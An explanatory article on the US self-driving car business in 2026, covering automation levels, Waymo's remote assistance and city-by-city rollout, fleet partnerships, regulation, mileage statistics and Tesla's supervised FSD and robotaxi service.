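# Robotaxi Services, Consumer Cars and Ride-Hailing Fleets: How Companies Are Bringing Self-Driving Cars to Market

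## Who builds the driver, who owns the car and who sells the ride

A self-driving car uses sensors and a computer to do some or all of a human driver's work. Companies in the United States bring these cars to the public in several ways. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. Tesla sells cars that steer and brake while the owner watches, and hopes to make them driverless. It has also run a taxi service since June 2025. Uber and Lyft, the two big American ride-hailing apps, offer rides in other companies' self-driving cars. Most carmakers sell automated steering and braking as features of ordinary cars.

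People use the word "self-driving" for all of this. It covers very different amounts of human work, and very different businesses.

### The levels of automation

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that could drive anywhere a person could). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) distinguishes them mainly by who has to watch the road and who has to act when the system fails.

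At Level 2, or supervised driving, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the driver's seat must watch throughout and be ready to take over "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation* from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, defines that person as still driving, even with both feet off the pedals.

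At Level 3, or eyes-off driving, the car drives itself in set conditions, such as a slow motorway jam. The human may look away but must respond when the system reaches its limits and alerts them to take over. At Level 4, or driverless operation, the human has no such duty. The car drives itself within a set area and set conditions, and reaches a safe stop without human help if something breaks. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), labels Level 3 "system drives, you must be available" and Level 4 "system drives, you ride".

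Levels 3 and 4 differ most clearly in what happens when a person ignores the car's request to drive. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, separates trips on which you must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety" from trips on which you must do so "in order to reach your destination". A person asleep in a Level 3 car is therefore a danger to other people, whereas one asleep in a Level 4 car may just arrive late.

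A system's operating area is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which it may drive. The level does not measure the size of that area. A shuttle that circles one car park in dry weather can be Level 4, while a system that can handle most roads in the country is Level 2 if somebody has to watch it, so a higher level does not always mean a more capable system. The level also does not determine who pays after a crash, as SAE International's *Automated Driving* describes the levels as "technical rather than legal". Levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can change level during a journey.

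NHTSA's public guide to automation levels lists Level 4 as unavailable in any car that consumers can buy, so for now people who want to ride in a driverless car have to hail one.

### One driverless trip

Waymo's service is the best documented. Before offering rides in a new area, Waymo maps it in detail, including lane markers, stop signs, kerbs and crosswalks. The onboard computer then matches live sensor readings against that map to work out the car's exact position, because satellite signals can weaken.

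A rider opens an app and enters a destination inside the operating area. The app assigns a car, which arrives empty. According to Waymo (2024), its newest sensor set has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and several microphones, and covers up to 500 metres in every direction. The cameras pick up colour and detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture by day or night. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The microphones pick up sirens. Waymo's older Jaguar cars carry 29 cameras. The new set needs fewer because each one has a higher resolution, and Waymo (2026) says this lowers the cost.

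The driving software then identifies the objects around the car, predicts the paths each of them might take, and picks a lane, speed and line that avoid them. It repeats this many times a second. A second computer runs in the background and can stop the car if the first one fails, and the steering, brakes and power supply also have backups. A Level 4 car needs these backups because no human is there to take over, and they add to its cost.

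Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how remote assistance works when a car comes to roadworks with cones in an odd pattern. The car sends a question to a person in an office, such as which lane the cones close. The agent looks at live video from the outside cameras and a 3D model of the scene, rewinding if necessary, and answers. In harder cases, the agent can propose a path, for instance over a private driveway, which the software normally avoids, to let a truck out of a blocked street. The software keeps driving while it waits, and it can reject or delay the suggestion, as it did in one of Waymo's examples when a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path.

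Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to be driving them by remote control. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States handle collisions and calls with the police.

Other developers differ in how much control they give remote staff. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven developers in February 2026. Replying for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff can advise a truck but cannot steer it. Tesla replied that, as a last resort, its staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo said it has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move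 off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but that nobody had used it outside training.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argues that the raw count means little because its software resolves most requests before an agent answers. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it.

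Markey's staff also raised a case that tests the companies' main assurance, that the software will ignore bad advice. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information. The software can reject bad advice well when it clashes with something the sensors detect, such as the cyclist. It is much less able to do so when the car has asked for help because the software could not interpret the scene, since it then has little to check the answer against.

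This is why experts disagree over what to call the arrangement. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suggests that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help. The transport newsletter Changing Lanes compares the agents to air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft without flying them, and contrasts them with staff at the Chinese developers Baidu and WeRide, who it says do steer remotely. Changing Lanes is more convincing on who must watch the road, because Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars continuously, and a car that loses its connection is designed to find a place to pull over. But Koopman is right that a human can make a single judgement for the car, and the school bus case shows that this judgement can be critical.

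Some problems need a person at the car. If a car stops and cannot go on, Waymo sends roadside staff, who drive the rider the rest of the way. Emergency crews can also move a car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who climbed into the front seat of a Waymo, spent nearly a minute switching off the system with the company's help, and drove the car into a nearby garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes.

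A taxi driver does small things at drop-off other than driving, like waking the passenger. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who was riding home late from a birthday party and next remembered Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. Remote agents therefore also check whether a car is empty and clean.

A robotaxi that is dirty or low on charge goes to a depot, where people clean, charge and repair it. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker whose job includes the task in the title. Byrom (2026), in *Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet*, reported that an 80,000-square-foot depot near Nashville's airport was due to open in October 2026.

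### Five jobs

That trip involved five jobs: building the driving system, making the vehicle, owning the fleet, running the depots and selling the ride. A traditional taxi driver with their own cab buys the car and does the other four jobs. Robotaxis carry paying passengers with no human driving, and the companies behind them divide up the jobs in many different ways.

Waymo is a developer, meaning a company that builds the driving system. It describes itself as building "a Driver and not a vehicle". It buys base cars, currently the Hyundai Ioniq 5 and the Ojai, which the Chinese group Geely makes, and fits them with its sensors and computers at a factory near Phoenix.

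Waymo mostly hires fleet operators to run its depots, and the operator varies by city. These companies own, charge, clean or repair cars regardless of who made the driving system. In Dallas, the car rental company Avis runs the depots, while Waymo sells the rides on its own app (Gullapalli, 2025, *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Dallas by 2026*). Moove took on Phoenix and Miami (Gopal, 2024, *Moove partners with Waymo on urban mobility*). The Spanish company Avomo is in charge of Austin and Atlanta, according to the trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech (*Waymo hits 500K rides/week*). In San Diego, the fleet management firm Element runs the depots and also looks after charging equipment and compliance (Used Car News, *Fleet Management Firm Partners with Waymo*).

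Waymo also shares ride sales with other companies. In Austin and Atlanta it works with Uber, a platform whose app matches riders with cars and keeps a share of the fare. Waymo and Uber are partners in some cities and rivals in others, and Uber has backed both Avomo and Moove, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet's Waymo Taps Avis For Dallas Robotaxi Rollout* (2025). In September 2026, Nashville became the first city with Waymo rides on the Lyft app, according to Tamburin and Muller's *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* (2026). Lyft's fleet business, Flexdrive, also operates the depot there, according to AV Fleet Tech's *Inside last week*.

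Tesla does nearly everything itself. Its letter to Markey makes a point of this: its staff design, build, sell and service its products in-house.

| Job | Waymo | Tesla | Uber | Lyft | Typical automaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the driving system | Itself | Itself | Partners, including Waymo | Partners, including Waymo | Own engineers and outside suppliers |
| Make the vehicle | Buys base cars, fits its own sensors | Itself | Partners | Partners | Itself |
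| Own the fleet | Mostly itself | Itself for robotaxis; customers own the cars it sells | Mostly partners | Mostly partners | Customers |
| Run the depots | Mostly hired operators | Itself | Mostly partners, some with Uber's backing | Itself in Nashville | None; dealers service the cars |
| Sell the ride | Own app; Uber or Lyft in some cities | Own app | Itself | Itself | Sells the car, not a ride |

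The table shows the usual arrangement in late 2026, though individual deals differ. The car's owner has paid for it whether or not anyone rides in it, and so carries most of the risk if riders are slow to come. An automaker passes that risk to the customer when it sells the car, while Waymo mostly keeps it.

### Who gives permission

American law regulates the vehicle separately from its use. NHTSA, which is responsible for the vehicle, sets federal safety standards, collects crash reports and can press for a recall, a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and the agency checks afterwards rather than approving cars before they go on sale. In September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or brake pedal, and a day later NHTSA opened an audit of the company's certification (Condon, 2026,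 *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, operates under an exemption granted by the agency.

States decide who may operate on their roads. In California, a developer needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy self-driving cars, and a state commission licenses paid rides. Other states require much less. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the school bus case, can recommend changes but cannot make rules. No federal standard covers remote assistance.

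### What counts as a mile

Companies often cite miles driven, but Waymo's and Tesla's totals measure different things. Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, while Tesla's customers have covered billions of miles with its supervised system switched on.

Suppose a hypothetical system makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and an attentive human catches 99 out of 100 of them. The record would show one crash per million miles, but without the human, the same software would crash every 10,000 miles. The crash record from supervised driving reflects the software and the person together, and it cannot separate them on its own. It can also make the software look worse than it is, since a bored driver may cause a crash that has little to do with the software. A driverless car has no human driver to catch its mistakes. Remote staff can help with a puzzling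 scene, but they are not there to brake for a child in the road.

The same reasoning applies to a taxi with a safety monitor, an employee in the car who can intervene. Its miles should be counted as supervised, even if the passenger has paid a fare.

Supervised and driverless miles are also driven under different conditions. An owner chooses when to use a supervised system and can switch it off when the road looks difficult. A driverless car has to handle whatever it meets inside its operating area, though the developer chooses that area. Some driverless miles are also driven without a paying customer. In early 2026, Waymo's cars drove four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about ten miles per ride, including the driving between customers.

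When a driver takes over just before a crash, it can be unclear whether to count the system as driving. Tesla's safety statistics include crashes within five seconds after the system switches off, while the federal reporting rule covers those within thirty. A crash ten seconds after the driver takes over would therefore fall under the federal rule but be left out of Tesla's statistics. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to examine this difference.

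## Waymo: build the driver and run the service city by city

Waymo's argument for running its own service is mostly about control. The company that builds the driving system also chooses the streets, hours and weather in which the cars operate, and can change the software in every car. If a trip goes wrong, the rider, the police and the regulator all know whom to call. A carmaker that sells supervised driving lets its customers make many of the decisions about where, when and in what weather to use it.

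In 2026 Waymo used this control often. It paused Bay Area service when storms arrived on November 23 and gradually restarted it two days later, according to FutureSearch's forecasting page *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure*. It offered accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds first in Phoenix, then to a few Nashville teenagers, and in September to the rest of Nashville. It also stopped freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, according to Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

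The drawback is that every car runs the same driving software, so a flaw can affect the whole fleet, while a human taxi driver's mistakes are limited to one car. When Waymo's software misread a police officer's hand signal, the recall covered all 4,488 of the company's cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Running the service also means that a regulator can ask one company for records of every trip. Waymo would not tell Senator Markey how often its cars need remote assistance, but its California filings give a partial answer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that remote staff helped stopped cars in the state 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. The cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter.

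### How a city opens

Waymo opens each city in stages, gradually taking its employees out of the cars. It first makes a detailed map, which the cars later use to work out their position. The cars then drive themselves with a safety monitor behind the wheel, whom Waymo calls a specialist. Next, the cars run without the specialist, and for a while only Waymo employees may ride. Waymo then invites members of the public in batches from an interest list. Finally, anyone can download the app and book a ride.

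Before its cars drive without a specialist, Waymo puts the system through a formal safety review and publishes the criteria. Waymo writes those criteria and decides whether it has met them, so it controls how strict the review is.

In San Diego, Waymo went from announcement to full public service in just 14 weeks, though the mapping and supervised testing came earlier. On July 8, 2026, it announced that it would soon drive there without specialists, for employees only. The first public riders got in at the start of September, and the service opened to everyone on October 14.

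Waymo carried only invited riders for between five and eight months in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, compared with about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. Invited rides began in all three Texas cities in February, on the same day as in Orlando. Dallas opened to everyone on August 4, after nearly 150,000 people from the interest list had ridden, and Houston followed on August 20. San Antonio opened on October 14, the same day as San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

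Part of the explanation may be that the software now adapts to a new city several times faster. But an interest list also limits demand on a small fleet, and at the start of September Waymo had only about 100 cars in Dallas and a few dozen in San Antonio. The length of the stage probably depends on how many cars Waymo can spare as well as on how much it trusts them.

Waymo repeats the stages for each new kind of road and each new vehicle. In Dallas, it planned to drive freeways without a specialist before letting the public use them, and it was doing the same at the Love Field airport terminals. In Las Vegas, it opened to riders in September and added the airport on October 21 for people who already had access. Its operating area there was 24 square miles, and it did not take airport passengers beyond that.

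### The cars

Waymo's older cars are electric Jaguars to which it added its own equipment. Its current, sixth-generation driving system uses fewer cameras and goes into two newer vehicles from other carmakers.

One is the Ojai, a van from Geely's Zeekr brand. Waymo gave the public its first rides in the Ojai in May 2026 and opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). Las Vegas was the first city to open with a fleet made up mainly of Ojais, according to *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026). In October Waymo added a silver version with softer seats and a wireless phone charger, and it was increasing production at its plant in Mesa, Arizona.

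The other is the Hyundai Ioniq 5. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that Waymo would soon add Hyundai cars from a new factory in Georgia, but Waymo did not begin driving them autonomously, with specialists on board, until July 2026. FutureSearch expects them to join the service in December. Having two suppliers protects Waymo if one runs into trouble, which matters because one of them is Chinese.

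Like Waymo, Amazon's Zoox builds the driving system and runs the rides, but it also designs the vehicle from scratch. The small, boxy vehicle has two pairs of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. It can drive in either direction, so it never has to turn around. Zoox began free public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in parts of San Francisco two months later. In early 2026, Liedtke of the Associated Press still described it as testing in only a few cities.

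Zoox's car has no driver's seat, so the whole cabin can be designed around riders. But Zoox depends on its federal exemption, because the safety standards assume that a car has controls for a human. Waymo avoids that problem by buying cars with steering wheels. The wheel is also useful in an emergency. A police officer drove a stopped Waymo into a garage, which would not have been possible with a Zoox.

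### How large the service is

Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026, up from 3,871 in June and about 3,000 in February. It publishes its ride totals less regularly:

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 17, 2026 | "Over half a million" |

The last two entries are nearly the same, although the fleet grew a lot between them. Alphabet left the weekly figure out of its results calls in July and October. FutureSearch estimates that the true number in November was between 550,000 and 700,000, mainly because weekly driverless miles rose from 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November.

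More miles do not always mean more rides, however. In California, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of the third-quarter miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Part of the reason may be that Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer. In September, rides in the state rose to a record of about 357,000 a week, about 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in the best weeks of April.

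California therefore supplies somewhere between half and 70% of all Waymo's rides. The fleet is similarly concentrated. Waymo does not publish a figure for each city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passed on estimates by Bloomberg from the start of September, here converted to square miles:

| Area | Cars | Operating area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | About 330 |
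| Los Angeles | Over 900 | About 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | About 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | About 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | About 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | About 100 |
| Nashville | Over 100 | About 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | About 50 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | About 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | About 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | About 60 |
| Denver | Dozens | About 60 |

More than half of Waymo's cars were in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Los Angeles had about seven cars per square mile and Houston about one, so waits for a ride can differ greatly between the places Waymo serves.

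Waymo's service area is growing quickly. In May the company announced that it would soon cover more than 1,400 square miles across 11 cities. On October 27 it said it would add nearly 250 more within a week, in five areas where it already carried riders. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Los Angeles gained the coast south to Torrance and San Diego gained the north as far as La Jolla. Nashville's area expanded to reach the zoo, and coverage in the east of Orlando nearly doubled. In the Bay Area, riders gained access to Berryessa, a train station in the south. With the four cities that had opened since May, Waymo's total coverage was probably above 1,700 square miles.

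Quartz (2026) listed 11 Waymo cities in July: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville, Orlando, Phoenix, San Antonio and San Francisco. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the start of September, matching Waymo's announced count. Las Vegas became the 15th two weeks later, and *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) also gave a count of 15 at the end of October.

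Other sources give different counts. Herger's blog gave 13 metropolitan areas on September 1 and 16 on September 14, although only Las Vegas opened in between. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, a CNN report from November 17 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), gave 13 operating areas and attributed the number to Waymo. The report names Austin as one of the 13, so the lower count does not come from leaving out both Austin and Atlanta, where riders book through Uber. Waymo may group some neighbouring cities together, or someone may have used an old list. Fifteen is the best count for the autumn of 2026 because each of the 15 areas has a name and an opening date.

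### Who pays for it

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Analysts had put its worth at about $30 billion five years earlier (Fortune, 2026). Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) named the outside firms Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital as leaders of the round. But Bloomberg had earlier reported that Alphabet would put in $13 billion of the total, as its *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) noted. If that is right, outsiders supplied about $3 billion, and the $126 billion valuation is largely based on what Alphabet paid for shares in its own subsidiary.

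In October Waymo borrowed money for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan from a group that included Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The credit news service Octus had earlier reported that Waymo wanted $2 billion to $3 billion, and quoted a source who thought even that would be among the largest such financings for a company without positive operating earnings. So lenders were keen to lend, although they may have been counting on Alphabet as much as on robotaxis.

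Before the deal closed, Reuters relayed a report that the interest rate on the debt could be more than five percentage points above the benchmark. On $5 billion, those five points would add $250 million a year in interest.

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss. It reports combined results for Other Bets, a division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses. According to Hong, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Its revenue grew by only 8% in a year when Waymo's California rides grew by about half, so the division's revenue is a poor guide to Waymo's. Its loss is a somewhat better guide to Waymo's loss because the other businesses are small, but nobody outside Alphabet knows the split.

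If the whole loss were Waymo's and stayed the same, the $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026 would last about two and a half years, or less if it keeps buying cars by the thousand. The company could reasonably answer that much of the loss comes from cities that have only just opened and will bring in more money later, but that would be easier to believe if Waymo published separate accounts.

### Is it too slow?

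The main objection to Waymo's approach is that it takes too long and costs too much. Google began the project in 2009, and it has since received about $27 billion from Alphabet and outside investors, according to the trade site EVMagz. Seventeen years after it began, most Americans still cannot hail a Waymo. Before selling rides in a new city, Waymo needs a map, test drivers, a depot and permits, and it has to buy dozens of cars. A carmaker that could make its customers' existing cars driverless would not have to buy that fleet.

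Waymo has fallen far short of its own early forecasts, which supports the critics. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced that they would build up to 20,000 self-driving Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. More than eight years later, Waymo has fewer than 4,500 cars of all makes and gives somewhere between 70,000 and 100,000 rides a day.

Waymo's forecasts for individual cities have been more accurate. In 2025 it promised to start service in Dallas in 2026, and invited riders were using it by February. In November 2025 it announced service in Tampa, New Orleans and Minneapolis. Service began in Tampa within a year, but had still not begun in the other two cities in autumn 2026.

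How well Waymo did on its main forecast for 2026 depends on the wording. Hong writes that its February funding would help Waymo "expand into" more than 20 additional cities during the year, and it had opened nine by the end of October. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo Confirms $16 Billion Round At $126 Billion Valuation* describes a plan to "lay the groundwork" in more than 20. Waymo has met that goal, since it had also listed 15 more American cities, London and Tokyo as next. But groundwork can take a long time. Waymo has begun it in Toronto and expects its first riders there in 2028.

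Waymo aims to provide one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but it is very unlikely to reach that target. FutureSearch's middle estimate for the next official figure is 650,000.

Waymo answers the criticism that it is slow by pointing to its pace in 2026. After taking 17 years to reach six metropolitan areas, it added nine more in less than eight months. It opened four cities on one day in February and three on one day in September. When it announced the February funding, it said it was "no longer proving a concept". On this view, Waymo spent the slow years building a driver that it can now copy into any number of cars, and each new city takes less time than the last. The company also says that taking its time made the driver safer, and its own analysis of 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

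The reply is convincing about opening in new cities, because Waymo has now done it many times and the later openings were faster. It is less convincing about cost, because Waymo can copy its software for free but has to buy every car it adds. At the start of September, Waymo was serving Houston, a metropolitan area of more than seven million people, with a little over 50 cars.

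## Tesla: sell the car first and make it driverless later

Waymo buys its own fleet, but Tesla wants its customers to buy the cars. The price of a Tesla includes the cameras and computer that the driving software needs, and Tesla sells the software separately. Tesla collects examples of difficult junctions and odd behaviour by other drivers from its customers' cars, and trains the next version of the software on them. Once the software can drive safely with nobody watching, Tesla plans to send it to those cars as an update. Owners could then lend their cars to a ride network while they are at work or asleep, and Tesla would have taxis across the country without paying for them.

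On paper, this is a strong plan. Tesla has delivered more than ten million cars, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026). Customers had driven over six billion miles with the supervised system by October 2025, as Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported. That is more than 20 times the driverless miles Waymo had covered by the middle of 2026, although a human was watching the road for all of Tesla's miles. Car sales also help pay for the research. Tesla's net profit fell 43% from a year earlier to $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the Alphabet division that includes Waymo made a loss. Tesla also held about $45 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can afford to wait.

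### What exists today

Much of the confusion about Tesla's progress comes from mixing up supervised driving in customers' cars, driverless operation of those cars, and Tesla's own taxi fleet.

| | Who owns the car | Who watches the road | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | The customer | The customer, all the time | On sale, with 1.74 million paying users at the end of September |
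| Tesla's Robotaxi service | Tesla | Mostly nobody in Texas and Florida; an employee in the San Francisco Bay Area | Open to riders in all three places |
| Driverless operation of a customer's own car | The customer | Nobody | Not available in ordinary Teslas; first privately owned Cybercabs due in December |

Tesla offers rides with an empty driver's seat in its own taxis. The plan's economics depend on a ride network of customers' cars, which does not exist yet.

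### How Tesla sells the software

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an optional extra on an ordinary Tesla. It follows a route, changes lanes, responds to traffic lights and parks at the end. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) includes the footnote "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous".

For years Tesla sold FSD mainly for a single payment, which reached $15,000 in the United States in 2022 and later fell to $8,000. Early in 2026 it withdrew that option in some markets, and most new users now pay monthly. The American subscription cost $99 a month at the start of 2026, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the price would rise as the software improved. Customers who paid $15,000 were largely paying for a driverless car that had not arrived. Subscribers pay for what the software does now and can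 cancel, so the change moves some of the risk of delay to Tesla.

Tesla had 1.74 million paying FSD users at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026). It had 1.48 million at the end of June. Tesla uses the counting rule from Musk's 2025 pay award, which includes monthly subscribers and people who paid in full but excludes free trials. An owner who paid in full in 2019 therefore counts, even if they seldom use the system.

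More than 75% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America in the third quarter came with an FSD subscription, up from just over 55% in the second. However, a subscription taken out with a new car is only weak evidence that the buyer will still be paying for it a year later.

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in April 2026 that the company now treats FSD as the product and the car as "only the delivery mechanism", according to Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the call. But FSD still brings in only a small share of Tesla's revenue. If all 1.74 million users paid $99 a month, it would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, or 2% of the total. The true figure is probably lower, since people who bought the software outright pay no monthly fee. Tesla is still mainly a car company, although FSD costs very little to copy and so makes up a larger share of its profit than of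 its sales.

FSD also needs approval in many countries. It went on sale in the Netherlands first and is now sold in nine European Union countries, where more than 100,000 people use it. China has not given full approval. Musk said in October 2026 that competition from Chinese carmakers was fierce and that Tesla had not yet built a real lead there.

### Ten years of dates

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. Musk said one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he forecast that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Dow (2026) writes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Tesla has said "end of next year" every year for a decade.

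Musk's later promises were more specific. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that he planned to launch unsupervised driving in Austin by June and in other American cities soon after. He then set a goal of covering half the US population by the end of 2025. In October he cut that goal to eight to ten cities, according to the investor site Longport.

| Date of promise | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened |
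|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A coast-to-coast drive with no human help by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not do it |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| October 2024 | The Cybercab in production before 2027, for under $30,000 | Production began in 2026; price $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription |
| January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025 | Service began in June 2025 with safety monitors; the first rides without them came in early 2026 |
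| October 2025 | Eight to ten metro areas by the end of 2025 | Two: Austin and the Bay Area |
| April 2026 | Robotaxis in "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026 | Driverless rides in two states, Texas and Florida, by early December |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" | In October, Tesla moved this to about the second quarter of 2027 |

Tesla has kept some of its promises. The Cybercab reached production when Musk said it would and at the price he gave. In April 2026, Tesla promised a version of FSD for older cars by the end of June, and it reached American customers on time. But Tesla does not consistently build its products on schedule. It has delayed its new Roadster sports car at least eight times since 2017, according to *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026).

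Musk's predicted dates were least accurate when they depended on removing human supervision. Tesla only partly kept its promise for June 2025. It started paid rides in Austin that month, but with an employee in each car.

### Austin: from safety monitors to empty front seats

Tesla's taxi service opened in June 2025 in a small area around downtown Austin and South Congress Avenue. It used the Model Y, which Tesla also sells to families, and at first carried only invited riders. A safety monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car. By the end of 2025, the service ran only in Austin and the Bay Area and still had monitors, according to Rallies' *Tesla Q3 EPS Tops Estimates, Insiders Sell $53.5M, Robotaxi Rollout Delayed*.

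The first paid rides with no monitor came early in 2026. According to a transcript on Stock Alarm, Musk said that Tesla picked these rides at random from ordinary bookings, and that a second car had followed behind until about the day before he spoke. For months afterwards, only some cars had monitors. In August, more than a year after Tesla's first robotaxi ride, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them.

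Tesla then expanded faster. It had added Dallas and Houston by April 2026, and it started unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Over the summer it was preparing to serve Phoenix and Las Vegas. By November it was also serving Fort Worth and San Antonio, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

Tesla also calls its Bay Area service Robotaxi, but an employee sits at the wheel and supervises FSD, and the company operates under a California permit for chartered cars with drivers. These cars are not robotaxis in the usual sense, and their miles count as supervised.

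Tesla's fleet drove few miles without a monitor until the autumn. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles in early September (TechRadar, *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*). The total had nearly doubled by the end of the month. In the week ending October 18, the fleet drove 558,000 miles without a monitor, 438,000 of them in Austin (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

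Musk responded to the Austin figure by writing that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". The comparison was between Tesla's best week in Austin and Waymo's average there from April to June, 406,000 miles a week. Lambert notes that Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationally in the spring, seven times as many as Tesla in October. Still, Tesla passed Waymo's spring average in Austin less than a year after its first ride there without a monitor, which few of its critics expected.

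On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed ten million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total included supervised miles. Other figures suggest that most of the miles were driverless. The fleet had covered nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September and was driving about 230,000 miles a day by early December, roughly three times the October rate. Steady growth between those two rates would add seven to eight million miles. At about 1.6 million miles a week, Tesla would be at a little over a quarter of Waymo's late-November pace, if the daily figure also excludes supervised miles.

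### How many cars, and where they can go

Tesla does not publish a simple count of its taxis, so outsiders use Texas state records. At the start of September, these listed 420 autonomous Teslas, of which 45 were Cybercabs. By late November they listed 1,107 Cybercabs, after Tesla registered 285 in a single day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had logged only 518 of them on the road. Some of the others were probably in service but unrecorded, and some may have been parked and idle.

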